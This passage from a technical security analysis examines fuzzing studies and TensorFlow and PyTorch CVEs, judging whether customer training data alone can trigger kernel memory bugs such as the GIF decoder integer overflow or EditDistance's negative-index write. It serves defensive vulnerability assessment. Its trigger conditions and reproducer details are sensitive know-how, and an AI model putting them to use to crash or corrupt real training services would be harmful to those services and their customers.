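| Data type | – | 8 (3%) | – | 6 (6%) |
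| Total | 86 | 278 | 49 | 98 |

The row for non-tensor arguments includes flaws where the argument conflicts with a tensor, such as an axis number that exceeds the tensor's number of dimensions.

For TensorFlow, extreme values account for about 25% of the flaws in both datasets. Orion's records also help fill IvySyn's largest gap, non-tensor arguments, which account for 35% of Orion's records but none of IvySyn's TensorFlow reproducers. The 25% is again only an upper limit on the share of flaws that data can trigger, since Shiri Harzevili and colleagues don't separate parameter tensors from data tensors.

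The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because IvySyn's alterations came from a study of TensorFlow CVEs, and Orion's rules came from many of the same advisories. The 278 TensorFlow entries also include only 220 unique records, so some flaws count more than once.

For PyTorch, extreme tensor values account for 38% of Orion's records but none of IvySyn's reproducers. A likely reason is that the two studies counted different things. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues searched for PyTorch issues using terms such as "wrong result" and "memory leak", as well as terms for memory errors. Their extreme values also include NaN, which can spoil a calculation without crashing it. When they later ran Orion, 57.8% of the PyTorch vulnerabilities they reported were unrelated to crashes, compared with 10% for TensorFlow.

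The most common problem in the TensorFlow shape group is a mismatch between two tensors, with 70 records. One example is an operator that adds a sparse tensor to an ordinary one. A sparse tensor is stored as a list of positions and a list of their values, which should be the same length, but the kernel didn't check that they were. A reproducer can pass lists of different lengths, while a service that builds both lists from the same customer record would normally keep the lengths equal, even if the record is strange.

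Orion has the same limitation as the other operator fuzzers. For each argument of a function, it applies every rule that fits the argument's type. It also tests internal functions that ordinary users rarely call. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues used it to report 135 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow 2.13.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1, and developers had confirmed 76 when the paper appeared.

### GPU-Fuzz and silent errors

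IvySyn would have missed many of the bugs that Li and colleagues found with GPU-Fuzz in 2026. GPU-Fuzz describes operators with equations and limits, such as the formula for a convolution's output height, and has 45 of these constraints for 13 operators. A solver finds shapes and settings that satisfy an operator's constraints. GPU-Fuzz then rules out one of those values and runs the solver again. Repeating this many times moves the tests towards legal but unusual combinations.

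GPU-Fuzz then runs each combination under compute-sanitizer, Nvidia's memory checker for GPU code, which can catch a bad access even when nothing crashes. It found 13 bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle, another framework. By the paper's own list, six of the 13 were silent memory errors: the five silent corruptions already mentioned, and an out-of-bounds read that went unnoticed until a later crash. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the bugs were silent memory errors.

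Some of these cases combined ordinary inputs with extreme settings. In one example, a 40 × 40 × 40 input goes to an adaptive pooling operator, which shrinks or stretches its input to a chosen size. The chosen width is 67,108,607, which a customer could not set by submitting a photo.

Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a model-level fuzzer, by running each on PyTorch five times, for four hours each time. GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors per run. NNSmith found none, though it did find almost 300 cases of inconsistent numerical results. This suggests that varying shapes and settings works better for finding memory errors than rearranging operators.

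GPU-Fuzz provides almost no evidence about whether particular tensor values trigger bugs, because it fills its tensors with ordinary random numbers and doesn't search for values that cause problems. Values also don't affect which memory the kernel uses in most of the operators it tests, such as convolution. It largely excludes operators that treat data as positions or row numbers.

### Starting from a model's inputs

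The best-known alternative to fuzzing operators is an older study, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), which examined sample applications for TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, PyTorch's predecessor. It covered what an attacker could do with malformed images, sound files, training data or models, and focused on malformed input.

The researchers list 15 CVEs, all in libraries that the frameworks or their sample applications relied on and none in an operator kernel. Eleven are in OpenCV, which reads and processes images. A crafted sound file alone could make a TensorFlow application hang, because a NumPy padding function never finished when it received an empty array. A crafted BMP image alone overflowed a buffer in OpenCV and gave the researchers remote control of a Caffe sample program.

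Fuzzers find bugs more easily in file decoders than in kernels, which could partly explain why decoders look more dangerous in these results. Xiao and colleagues report that coverage-guided fuzzers, which favour inputs that cause new parts of a program to run, work poorly on neural networks. In a classifier for handwritten digits, nearly every image goes through the same calculations, so coverage doesn't show which images are closer to causing a division by zero. The absence of kernel bugs from their list is therefore only weak evidence that images can't trigger any.

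Coverage-guided fuzzing of individual operators in these frameworks has since become more effective. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) presents FlashFuzz, in which a language model writes the code that turns a fuzzer's raw bytes into valid arguments for each function. At best, FlashFuzz covered about two to three times as much code as earlier fuzzers. It still calls one function at a time and sets all of that function's arguments.

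No published study appears to have fuzzed only the training examples in an ordinary TensorFlow or PyTorch training job, keeping the model and settings fixed while a sanitizer monitored memory. Such a study would directly test whether training data alone can trigger kernel bugs in that job. It would probably reveal more with text or sparse records than with resized photos, because text and sparse records can determine which rows of a table a kernel reads.

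## How many CVEs in one TensorFlow release could data alone trigger?

No fuzzing study has varied only the training examples, so the best substitute is to review a batch of CVEs by hand. TensorFlow's developers fixed 21 in March 2023. Training data alone could trigger two of them in a plausible pipeline, and another five are unclear, so the total is between two and seven. The other 14 require control of the model.

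These verdicts are this report's own interpretation of the advisories, not a classification by TensorFlow's maintainers. They are based on a reproducer for 13 of the flaws and a short description for the other eight. They don't take into account the patched code, which could reveal more ways to trigger the flaws than the advisories mention.

The batch consists of CVE-2023-25658 through CVE-2023-25676, plus CVE-2023-25801 and CVE-2023-27579. TensorFlow fixed them in version 2.12.0 and in 2.11.1, an update for users staying on 2.11. The batch is complete, small enough to check flaw by flaw, and the last large one TensorFlow published.

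Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2023) lists all 21 flaws, but TensorFlow's release notes for version 2.12.0 list only 19. One of the two missing entries is a crash in transposed 3D convolution, which is also one of the two flaws that data could plausibly trigger.

### Four questions for each flaw

The test has four questions:

1. Does an ordinary training model contain the operator?
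2. Is the bad argument an attribute, a parameter tensor or a data tensor?
3. If it is a data tensor, is its shape at fault or its values?
4. Does an earlier step in the pipeline prevent the bad input from arriving?

A flaw is rated "model control needed" if the bad argument comes from the program regardless of what the customer uploads. It is rated "reachable in some pipelines" if a plausible service, with a harmless model and sensible settings, would pass on the bad argument from a customer's upload. It is rated "unclear" if the public description doesn't identify the bad argument, or if the trigger would require the service to prepare its data in an unusual way.

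The test favors the attacker by assuming that the service runs a vulnerable version and has turned on any feature the flaw needs. According to their descriptions, five of the 21 flaws involve XLA, a compiler that can merge TensorFlow operators into faster machine code. A customer can't turn XLA on, so a service that never uses it can ignore those five.

| CVE | Operator or tool | Flaw | What the attacker must control | Verdict |
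|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023-25658 | GRUBlockCellGrad | Out-of-bounds read | Shape of a layer's bias | Model control needed |
| 2023-25659 | DynamicStitch | Out-of-bounds read | Row positions, or their shape | Unclear |
| 2023-25660 | Print | Null-pointer crash | `summarize` attribute | Model control needed |
| 2023-25661 | Convolution3DTranspose | CHECK failure | A zero among the input's dimensions | Reachable in some pipelines |
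| 2023-25662 | EditDistance | Integer overflow, then a hang | Number of dimensions of a sparse tensor | Model control needed |
| 2023-25663 | TensorArrayConcatV2 | Null-pointer crash | Handle of an internal array | Model control needed |
| 2023-25664 | AvgPoolGrad | Heap buffer overflow | Window, strides and a mismatched gradient | Model control needed |
| 2023-25665 | SparseSparseMaximum | Null-pointer crash | Structure of a sparse tensor | Unclear |
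| 2023-25666 | AudioSpectrogram | Division by zero | `stride` attribute | Model control needed |
| 2023-25667 | GIF decoder | Integer overflow, then a segfault | Frame count and dimensions of a GIF | Reachable in some pipelines |
| 2023-25668 | QuantizeAndDequantize | Out-of-bounds read | `axis` attribute | Model control needed |
| 2023-25669 | AvgPoolGrad with XLA | Division by zero | Window size and stride | Model control needed |
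| 2023-25670 | QuantizedMatMulWithBiasAndDequantize | Null-pointer crash | Bias and number ranges | Model control needed |
| 2023-25671 | tfg-translate | Out-of-bounds access | The graph given to a conversion tool | Model control needed |
| 2023-25672 | LookupTableImportV2 | Null-pointer crash | Number of dimensions of a table's values | Model control needed |
| 2023-25673 | TensorListSplit with XLA | Arithmetic crash | Not stated | Unclear |
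| 2023-25674 | RandomShuffle with XLA | Null-pointer crash | Not stated | Unclear |
| 2023-25675 | Bincount with XLA | Segfault | Shape of the weights | Unclear |
| 2023-25676 | ParallelConcat with XLA | Null-pointer crash | `shape` attribute | Model control needed |
| 2023-25801 | FractionalAvgPool, FractionalMaxPool | Double free | `pooling_ratio` attribute | Model control needed |
| 2023-27579 | TensorFlow Lite convolution | Division by zero | Filter's number of input channels | Model control needed |

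### Why 14 of the flaws need more than data

In six of the 14, the bad argument is an attribute. The reproducer in OSV's *TensorFlow vulnerable to seg fault in `tf.raw_ops.Print`* sets the operator to print zero items. The one in Fluid Attacks' *TensorFlow has Floating Point Exception in AvgPoolGrad with XLA* sets the pooling window and its strides to zero. A shop's photo can't change a 2 × 2 window to 0 × 0.

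Audio processing gives a similar result. AudioSpectrogram splits a recording into short windows and measures the frequencies in each. The code quoted in OSV's *TensorFlow has Floating Point Exception in AudioSpectrogram* (2023) reads the window size and stride as attributes, and the reproducer in Kodem Security's *CVE-2023-25666* sets the stride to zero. A customer who controlled every sample of the recording still could not change the number TensorFlow divides by.

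The fractional pooling flaw is a double free, meaning the program releases the same memory twice. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package*, the first and fourth elements of `pooling_ratio` must equal 1.0, because the operators can't pool across images or colour channels. Someone has to write a different ratio into the model to break that rule.

AvgPoolGrad's second flaw is a heap buffer overflow. The reproducer in GCVE's *TensorFlow has Heap-buffer-overflow in AvgPoolGrad* (2023) sets the window, the strides, the original input's shape and a gradient that doesn't fit them. During ordinary training, TensorFlow gets the shape and the gradient from the same forward pass, so they match even if a customer sends an unusual image.

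That reproducer also switches off TensorFlow's optimised routines for Intel processors. The crash in Fluid Attacks' *TensorFlow has Null Pointer Error in QuantizedMatMulWithBiasAndDequantize* requires them to be on, so the two flaws may need opposite settings. This operator multiplies matrices stored as 8-bit integers. The reproducer for its crash passes it a malformed bias and malformed number ranges, which would normally come from the model.

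Some of the other bad arguments are tensors, so they can be mistaken for data. GRUBlockCellGrad computes gradients for a GRU, a layer that processes a sequence one step at a time. In the reproducer from OSV's *TensorFlow vulnerable to Out-of-Bounds Read in GRUBlockCellGrad* (2026), the sequence data and both weight matrices have sensible shapes, but one bias is a single number where the layer expects a list. Training changes a bias's numbers but not its dimensions, as with a convolution's filter.

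TensorArrayConcatV2 takes a handle, which identifies an array that TensorFlow created earlier. The reproducer in CERT.dk's *TensorFlow has Null Pointer Error in TensorArrayConcatV2* (2023) passes a made-up handle consisting of the letters "a" and "b". Customer records may well end up inside such an array, but a customer cannot supply the handle.

Data alone would not normally trigger the crash in LookupTableImportV2, but this case is harder to rule out. The operator fills a lookup table, such as one that maps words to numbers, and a service might build that table from its customers' text. According to GitLab, the crash occurs when the `values` argument is a scalar, a single number with no dimensions. Even a dataset containing only one word would normally produce a one-item list, which has a different shape.

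The last two flaws lie outside ordinary training. One is in tfg-translate, a tool that converts computation graphs between formats, so an attacker would need to supply a graph. The other is in TensorFlow Lite, which runs finished models on phones and other small devices. It appears when someone constructs a model whose filter has fewer than one input channel.

### A GIF with too many frames

CVE-2023-25667 is the clearest example of a flaw that data alone could trigger. OSV's *TensorFlow vulnerable to segfault when opening multiframe gif* (2023) gives the condition as:

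2³¹ ≤ frames × height × width × channels < 2³²

The product is the number of values in the decoded animation. A signed 32-bit integer holds at most 2³¹ − 1, so a larger product overflows and typically becomes negative. The program then has the wrong size for an array it is about to fill.

OSV's example is a Full HD screen recording. Each frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and three colour channels, or 6,220,800 values. The product is just below the limit at 345 frames and exceeds it at 346, which is about 35 seconds of recording at ten frames a second. The upper end of the stated range is 690 frames. A smaller animation of 500 × 500 pixels needs 2,864 frames to reach the limit.

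The reproducer downloads a test file from TensorFlow's repository and passes its bytes to `tf.io.decode_gif`. It sets no attributes or parameter tensors. The file's contents determine everything in the formula, and the customer supplies the file.

A service might train models to recognise short animations, such as stickers in a chat app. Its program would read each GIF and use the operator to decode all the frames, which is an ordinary step in such a pipeline. The decoder is the first part of TensorFlow to examine the file, so resizing the frames afterwards would not protect the program.

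The service could reject the file before passing it to TensorFlow. A limit on upload size would be a weak defence, because GIF compresses plain or repetitive frames very well. A limit on decoded size works better but takes more effort, because a GIF stores its width and height near the beginning but not its number of frames, so a checker has to go through the file and count them. Services have another reason to limit decoded size, since even a bug-free decoder would need more than 2 GB of memory for the result.

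The photo service from earlier is less exposed. TensorFlow's ready-made loader for folders of images accepts GIFs but keeps only the first frame, so a long animation probably wouldn't cause the overflow. By the formula alone, a single frame would have to measure about 26,755 pixels on each side to reach the same product, and other checks might reject an image that large. A photo service that accepts only JPEG or PNG files wouldn't use the GIF decoder, provided it checks the files' contents rather than relying on their names.

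The reported impact is a crash. The severity score includes no loss of confidentiality or integrity, and the advisory doesn't mention code execution. Still, TensorFlow's current security policy lists GIF as safe for untrusted input, so an operator who follows the policy would have no particular reason to isolate this decoder.

### Three other plausible candidates

Transposed 3D convolution, which enlarges three-dimensional data such as medical scans, also passes the test. The program in OSV's *TensorFlow Denial of Service vulnerability* (2023) is the only one of the 13 reproducers that builds a model from a standard layer. The model handles a valid input normally, then aborts when one of the input's dimensions is zero.

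The attributes are ordinary and the filter is valid, so controlling the input's shape could be enough. MITRE's *CVE-2023-25661* requires only that the attacker can provide input to the layer. The reproducer makes a prediction, but training runs the same forward operator.

The fourth question narrows the result. A scan with no slices would have to get through file parsing and any cropping or resizing. The reproducer passes the input directly to the vulnerable layer, but a real network for scans usually has several layers before it, and each would have to pass the empty dimension along without raising an error. Some pipelines might let such a scan through, but a service that resizes every scan to fixed dimensions would not.

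The March 2023 flaw in EditDistance is a weaker candidate for triggering by data alone than the operator's use suggests. EditDistance counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, and developers use it to compare a speech model's output with a customer's transcript. But GCVE's *TensorFlow vulnerable to integer overflow in EditDistance* (2023) shows that the flaw occurs when a list of a sparse tensor's dimensions is empty. The crash that IvySyn found in this operator is a separate flaw.

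The list of dimensions would be empty only if the program declared a tensor with no dimensions. An empty transcript wouldn't normally cause this, because one transcript with no words has dimensions of 1 and 0, which is still a list of two entries. EditDistance is among the 14 because the customer's words don't affect how many dimensions the program declares.

Bincount is harder to classify. It counts how often each integer occurs, and it can give each occurrence a weight. Under XLA, it crashes if the weights have a different shape from the integers, unless the list of weights is empty. The integers and weights could both come from customer data, such as a shop's table with a product number and a quantity in every row.

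In that table, the two columns have the same length, and a program that doesn't use weights passes an empty list, which is allowed. The lengths could still differ if the service removed blank quantities but kept their product numbers. The customer would then trigger the crash by leaving a cell blank, but only because of a mistake in the service's code. GitLab's description doesn't show whether any common pipeline makes that mistake, so the verdict is "unclear".

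### DynamicStitch and SparseSparseMaximum

DynamicStitch combines several pieces of data into one array, using a list of positions to place each piece. According to OSV's *TensorFlow vulnerable to Out-of-Bounds Read in DynamicStitch* (2026), the operation reads outside its memory when the shape of the positions doesn't match the shape of the data. But the shapes match in the advisory's reproducer, which has five one-element lists of positions and five one-element lists of data. Its unusual input is the first position, 3,735,928,559, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer.

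If the fault lies in the shapes, the program would usually prevent it, because it prepares the positions and the data together. If a bad position is enough to cause the fault, controlling the values might be enough to trigger it, provided the positions come from the customer.

The contents of the data usually don't determine the positions passed to DynamicStitch. A typical model splits a batch into groups, processes each group differently and uses DynamicStitch to put the rows back in order. The program works out the positions by counting rows, regardless of what they contain. A service would be exposed if it used numbers from customer records directly as positions, such as the seat numbers in a booking file. That would be unusual, though not absurd, and the customer's number would also have to survive conversion to the integer type that the operator accepts.

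For SparseSparseMaximum, it is unclear how much one example covers. The operator compares two sparse tensors and keeps the larger value at each position. In the example from GCVE's *TensorFlow has Null Pointer Error in SparseSparseMaximum* (2023), the second tensor contains a value but no coordinate for it.

A malformed customer record is unlikely to cause exactly this. TensorFlow stores the coordinates as a table with one row per value and one column per dimension. The coordinates disappear only if the whole table has zero columns. A parser that turns text into sparse tensors normally fixes the number of columns in advance, so a bad line of text might cause an error, a missing row or a wrong coordinate, but not a table without columns.

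The reproducer alone would put this CVE under "model control needed". But the advisory gives the cause as "invalid sparse tensors" in general, and some other defects, such as an out-of-range coordinate, are much easier to produce from a bad record. If one of those also causes the crash, data alone could trigger it in some pipelines.

TensorListSplit and RandomShuffle are unclear because their short descriptions don't include which argument causes the crash. Both operators can handle customer data, but programs routinely shuffle and split ordinary batches, so the trigger is probably something less common.

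For a service that accepts ordinary files, the count is probably closer to two than seven. Data could trigger four of the five unclear flaws only if they were worse than their descriptions suggest or the program was unusual, and the fifth (Bincount) only if the service made a mistake. Some services may face fewer than two. One that trains on JPEG photos would face neither of the two reachable flaws, one that accepts animations might face the GIF flaw, and one that accepts medical scans might face the convolution flaw.

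### Severity scores point the wrong way

The two reachable flaws each score 6.5 for severity. At least ten of the other flaws in the batch score 7.5 or more, including nine that need model control. One of the nine is the QuantizeAndDequantize flaw, which scores 9.8. The reproducer in OSV's *TensorFlow has a heap out-of-buffer read vulnerability in the QuantizeAndDequantize operation* (2023) sets `axis` to 2,147,483,647. A service that patched in order of severity would therefore have fixed at least ten other flaws before the two its customers could trigger.

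The two reachable flaws score lower partly because the scorers assumed more specific conditions for attacking them. They assumed that the convolution's attacker has low privileges, such as a customer's account, and that someone has to open the GIF. Each assumption lowers that flaw's score from 7.5 to 6.5. In an automated training service, nobody needs to open the GIF, so 7.5 would fit better there. For most of the other flaws, the scorers assumed an attacker who has no privileges but can still choose an operator's settings over a network.

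Cybersecurity Help's wording has the same problem. It says a "remote attacker" can exploit 20 of the flaws, even when the trigger is a pooling window that only the model's author can choose. For the one exception, the convolution flaw, it says "remote user".

### The 33 CVEs of November 2021

A rougher check of an earlier batch gives a similar overall picture but a different set of triggers. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2021) describes 33 CVEs from November 2021 in a few sentences each. Three of them look reachable from data:

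- CVE-2021-41195 affects operators that combine rows with the same group number, for example by adding them up. A very large group number aborts the process. A service would be exposed if it used customers' own numbers, such as order numbers, to group the rows.
- CVE-2021-41226 affects SparseBinCount, which counts the integers in a sparse tensor. The kernel doesn't properly check those integers against the shape of its output, and can write outside its memory.
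- CVE-2021-41219 affects a matrix multiplication operator for matrices that contain many zeros. It can overflow a buffer if one of the dimensions is zero, which might happen if a service discards invalid records and has none left in a batch.

It is unclear whether data alone could trigger a few others, including one that requires a sparse tensor with different numbers of positions and values. Most of the rest resemble the 14 flaws from March 2023. They involve a negative axis, an enormous output size, a pooling window of zero, or a tampered model or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

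In the November batch, a bad integer in an array that the program has already loaded could be enough to trigger two of the three reachable flaws, one of which causes an out-of-bounds write. Neither of the clearly reachable flaws in the March batch depends on the values in a loaded array. One depends on the size of a file's decoded contents and the other on a tensor's shape. Someone who had read only the March advisories might therefore have missed the risk from the numbers in a dataset after the files have loaded.

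The attacker labels in the November bulletin are a poor guide to whether data could trigger a flaw. The bulletin describes 22 of the flaws as open to a "remote attacker" and 11 as open to a "local user". Two flaws involve a negative `axis` in closely related operators, yet one is labelled remote and the other local. The group-number flaw is labelled local, although a customer's file could contain the number, and the flaw triggered by a zero `split_count` is labelled remote, although the model's author sets that value.

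### Why the batches don't give a percentage

Two out of 21 is about 10%, and three out of 33 is about 9%. These figures are not enough evidence to conclude that data can trigger roughly a tenth of TensorFlow's 400-odd CVEs.

The March batch is too small to give a precise estimate for the 429 records on Debian's list. Even if it were a random sample of them, finding two reachable flaws among 21 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 30% for the true share, or roughly 5 to 130 records. If all five unclear flaws were also reachable, the upper end would rise to about 57%.

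Each batch reflects what a few researchers were testing at the time, so neither is a random sample. Five of the March flaws involve XLA and two are in AvgPoolGrad, which shows how a single research interest can add several similar records at once. Someone who spent those months testing file decoders or sparse tables might have found many more reachable flaws. The maintainers' rules for assigning CVE numbers also affected which bugs were recorded.

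A larger sample would help with the first problem and perhaps the second, but calculating a percentage would still require defining a typical service. Attackers can reach the GIF flaw in a service that lets customers upload animations, but not in one that accepts only spreadsheets. Going through all 429 records would therefore give a different percentage for each kind of service.

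## When can the values in training data cause an out-of-bounds access?

A number in a customer's data can cause an out-of-bounds access if the kernel uses it to compute a memory address, the kernel's range check is missing or wrong, and the pipeline passes the number on unchanged. Kernels almost never compute addresses from pixels, sound samples or other measurements. They often do so from labels, product numbers and other integers, but TensorFlow and PyTorch now check most of these, and many pipelines replace the customer's numbers with their own.

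### Numbers that act as addresses

Most kernels, including those for convolution, matrix multiplication and averaging, only do arithmetic on floating-point data, so the values don't affect which memory they access.

An embedding lookup is different. An embedding is a table with a row of learned numbers for each word, product or other item, and the lookup fetches the rows that an example needs:

output[i] = table[id[i]]

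Here the kernel uses the customer's value, id[i], as the index into the table. If each row holds 768 numbers of four bytes each, row 5 starts 5 × 768 × 4 = 15,360 bytes into the table. If the table has 1,000 rows, numbered 0 to 999, row 1,000 doesn't exist, but the same calculation still produces an address, and the kernel will read from it unless a check stops it.

Class labels are also used as indices. The usual classification loss for one example is −ln p[label], where p is the list of probabilities the model gave to the classes, so the kernel has to fetch the entry of p at index label.

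| Operator | What the number selects | Where the number usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup, gather | A row to read | Token numbers, product numbers |
| Scatter | A row to write | The program, sometimes category numbers |
| Classification loss | The class to score | The example's label |
| CTC loss (for speech) | Symbols, and where each sequence ends | The transcript, and lengths that the program measures |
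| Bincount | A counter to increase | Category numbers |
| Segment sum | The group to add a row to | Group numbers |
| Sparse operators | The position of each value | The code that parses or batches the data |
| Substring operators | The start and length of a piece of text | The program, sometimes a customer's annotations |

Two of the November 2021 flaws fit this pattern: the abort caused by a very large group number and the out-of-bounds write in SparseBinCount.

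Floating-point numbers can also determine which memory a kernel reads when they specify a position in an image. TensorFlow's `crop_and_resize` cuts boxes out of images, using floating-point coordinates for the corners of each box. Before version 2.4.0, a very large coordinate reached the CPU kernel as NaN, which has no integer equivalent, and the process crashed with a segfault (CVE-2020-15266). A shop that draws boxes around the products in its photos supplies these coordinates. The service could prevent the crash by trimming every box to the edges of its photo.

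### A negative position in EditDistance

A bad integer could once make EditDistance, the operator that counts the differences between sequences, write outside an array. Christou and colleagues found this flaw, CVE-2022-29208, with IvySyn.

As an illustration, suppose a service trains a speech model on phone calls with two speakers each. For each speaker, EditDistance compares the model's transcript with the customer's. It writes the results to a table with one row per call and one column per speaker. The table occupies a single stretch of memory, so the kernel converts the row and column to one position:

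position = 2 × call + 1 × speaker

The multipliers, 2 and 1, are the strides of the output. With four calls, the table has eight places, numbered 0 to 7. The result for call 3, speaker 1 goes in place 7. Call 4, speaker 0 would go in place 8, but the kernel requires the position to be less than 8, so it returns an error.

But for call −3, speaker 0, the position is 2 × (−3) + 1 × 0 = −6. This is also less than eight, so it passes the check, and the kernel writes to a location 24 bytes before the start of the array (six places of four bytes each).

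OSV's *GHSA-2r2f-g8mw-9gvr* (2022) confirms that the kernel checked only the upper limit. The developers added the missing lower-limit check in TensorFlow 2.9.0 and in updates to three older versions. The reproducer uses coordinates around −1.25 trillion, which cause a segfault. A small negative coordinate could be more useful to an attacker, because the write is more likely to land on memory that the process is using.

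Christou and colleagues conclude that an attacker could use the out-of-bounds write to take over the process. One obstacle is that the kernel writes edit distances, which are small counts or ratios, though the attacker would have much more control over where they are written.

By contrast, a customer who uploads recordings and transcripts can affect the edit distance but not where the program writes it. When the program builds the sparse tensor of labels, it numbers the calls in each batch 0, 1, 2 and so on, regardless of what the transcripts contain, so even a blank or absurd transcript doesn't produce a negative index.

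Christou and colleagues describe the coordinates as attacker-controlled. In their threat model, an attacker sends malformed input to an application built on a framework, and their main example of such an application is IBM's Watson Discovery. However, they don't trace a request through such an application to EditDistance.

Some services could still be vulnerable. If a customer uploaded a spreadsheet of transcripts with a column of call numbers, and the service copied that column directly into the coordinates, a typo such as −3 would be enough to trigger the flaw. A service would more naturally use the call number only to match each transcript to its recording, which would be safe. A customer who could upload a ready-made sparse tensor would also control the coordinates.

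OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3293* (2026) describes the 2023 flaw in the same operator, CVE-2023-25662. The code creates a list whose length is one less than the number of entries in a list of dimensions. If the list of dimensions is empty, the new list's length is −1, which is invalid, and the program hangs. The flaw doesn't depend on a position in the data, and the advisory doesn't report any write outside an array.

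The hang has a higher severity score (7.5) than the out-of-bounds write (7.1) because the scorers assumed a network attacker for the hang and a local one for the write.

Corgea's *Null pointer dereference in `EditDistance`* describes a third flaw, which is hard to trigger through a transcript. The reproducer's empty reference sequence resembles a blank transcript, but its other sequence has a coordinate of 247 in a tensor with a declared size of zero. The service's own code would have to create that contradiction.

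### CTC loss and speech transcripts

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) lets developers train a speech model without marking when each letter occurs in a recording. The model divides the recording into time steps and gives each symbol a probability at each step. One extra symbol, the blank, represents no new letter. The loss is:

loss = −ln Σ_π Π_t p[t, π_t]

The sum covers every way π of spreading the transcript across the time steps, where π_t is the symbol at step t. The kernel uses both the time step and the symbol number as indices, so it relies on valid symbol numbers and on correct lengths for the recording and the transcript.

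TensorFlow's CVE-2021-29613 covers three failures in this operator. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2021-29613 tensorflow* gives a reproducer for each:

| Failure | Model output (time steps × recordings × classes) | Symbol numbers | Recording lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | 10 × 16 × 0 | All −100 | All −100 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 7 × 2 × 0 | All −100 | All −100 |
| Null-pointer crash | 0 × 2 × 11 | None | All −100 |

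The first two need a model with no classes, which couldn't output any letters. The service fixes the number of classes when it designs the model. The third has 11 classes but no time steps, which might happen if every recording in a batch were empty. The cause would then be the data's shape rather than its values, and the program would still have to report a length of −100 for each recording.

The reproducers suggest that an attacker would need control of the model to cause the two memory errors. But each reproducer combines several bad inputs, so it's unclear which are necessary, and the advisory describes the cause only as "incomplete validation." If a bad symbol number were enough by itself, a customer's transcript might trigger the flaw.

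The transcript would first have to produce an invalid number. A speech pipeline usually converts letters to numbers using a fixed alphabet, and it may drop letters outside that alphabet or replace them with an "unknown" symbol. But a carelessly written program might look up each letter's position with Python's `find` method, which returns −1 for a missing letter. The program could then pass −1 to the loss function when a French name contains an "é".

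PyTorch's CVE-2025-3730 sounds similar, but it is triggered by empty inputs rather than by the values of symbol numbers. In *Submit #553645*, Default436352 (2025) reported to VulDB that `ctc_loss` crashes on an Nvidia GPU if every input except the number of classes is empty. The same call raises an ordinary error on a CPU. Miggo describes the fix as a check, added to both the CPU and GPU code, that the array of probabilities isn't empty. OSV's *CVE-2025-3730* marks the vulnerability as disputed. An empty batch could come from a service that discards bad recordings and has none left.

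Transcript labels, which PyTorch treats as class indices, may cause a separate problem when they are out of range. The forum post *Best practices to solve NaN CTC loss* warns that a label equal to the number of classes can fail silently. With 28 classes numbered 0 to 27, label 28 points just past the end of one recording's probabilities, usually to the start of the next recording's. A kernel without a range check would therefore read a plausible number from the wrong recording. The read would fall outside the array only for the last recording at the last time step. This would explain why the failure is silent, but it is an inference from how PyTorch arranges the array, not a documented vulnerability.

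Long transcripts have also triggered an indexing bug in PyTorch's CTC loss. An older change, *Fix native ctc_loss gradient indexing bug for large target sizes*, corrects how the loss finds positions when it calculates gradients. A customer can easily supply a long transcript, but it is unclear from the commit message whether the old code accessed memory out of bounds or only used the wrong values within bounds.

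The forum post also advises developers to drop blank transcripts and any that are longer than the model's output. If a transcript has more symbols than the recording has time steps, it can't be spread across them, so the sum in the formula is zero and the loss is infinite. A customer could cause this by attaching a page of text to a one-second recording. The infinite loss might spoil the training, but it can occur without an out-of-bounds memory access.

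### What the frameworks do with a bad index

For common operators, the documented responses to a bad index don't include an out-of-bounds access:

| Operator | TensorFlow, CPU | TensorFlow, GPU | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup, gather | Error | Zeros | Exception | Failed assertion |
| Scatter | Error | Skips the update | Exception | Failed assertion |
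| Classification loss | Exception | NaN | Exception | Failed assertion |

TensorFlow's embedding lookups normally use gather. If an index is out of bounds on a GPU, gather puts zeros in the result. Another page of the documentation says that indices are ["never validated on GPU"](S12).

That TensorFlow wording probably means the GPU kernel doesn't report an error, because it must still compare the index with the table's size to know when to return zeros.

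According to TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.tensor_scatter_nd_update*, an out-of-bounds index causes an error on a CPU and is ignored on other devices. Android's copy of the GPU code, *scatter_nd_op_gpu.cu*, includes an out-of-bounds flag for each index, which is consistent with that description.

An out-of-range class label can do more damage to a model than an out-of-range row number. On a GPU, TensorFlow returns NaN for the example with the bad label and also fills that example's row of the gradient with NaN. The gradient for the model's weights adds up contributions from the whole batch, and any sum that includes NaN is NaN. One bad label can therefore ruin the weights in a single training step, unless the program checks for NaN before updating them. If each customer has their own model, a customer's bad label can ruin only that customer's model.

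PyTorch fails more abruptly on a GPU. In one error report on GitHub, a training run stopped after an "index out of bounds" assertion failed. The GPU runs separately from the Python program, so the error can surface later, at an unrelated line of code. After such a failure, the process normally can't use the GPU again until it restarts, so the program can't catch the exception and skip the bad example as it could on a CPU. For a service that trains on many customers' data in one process, the effect is much like a CHECK failure in TensorFlow.

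These assertions are important for memory safety, as a mistake in PyTorch 1.5.0 showed. In a forum thread, *Why is nn.Embedding behaving differently on CPU and GPU?*, a user creates an embedding table with a single row and asks for rows 1, 2 and 3, none of which exist. The CPU raises an exception, but the GPU returns numbers, most of which change from one call to the next. According to the reply, the developers had accidentally disabled some GPU assertions in version 1.5.0 and restored them in 1.5.1.

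The first three numbers in the user's output are 1.4013 × 10⁻⁴⁵, 0 and 2.8026 × 10⁻⁴⁵. They have the same bits as the start of a list of 64-bit integers beginning 1, 2. This matches the row numbers the user had requested, so the GPU kernel probably read past the end of the table and into its own list of inputs.

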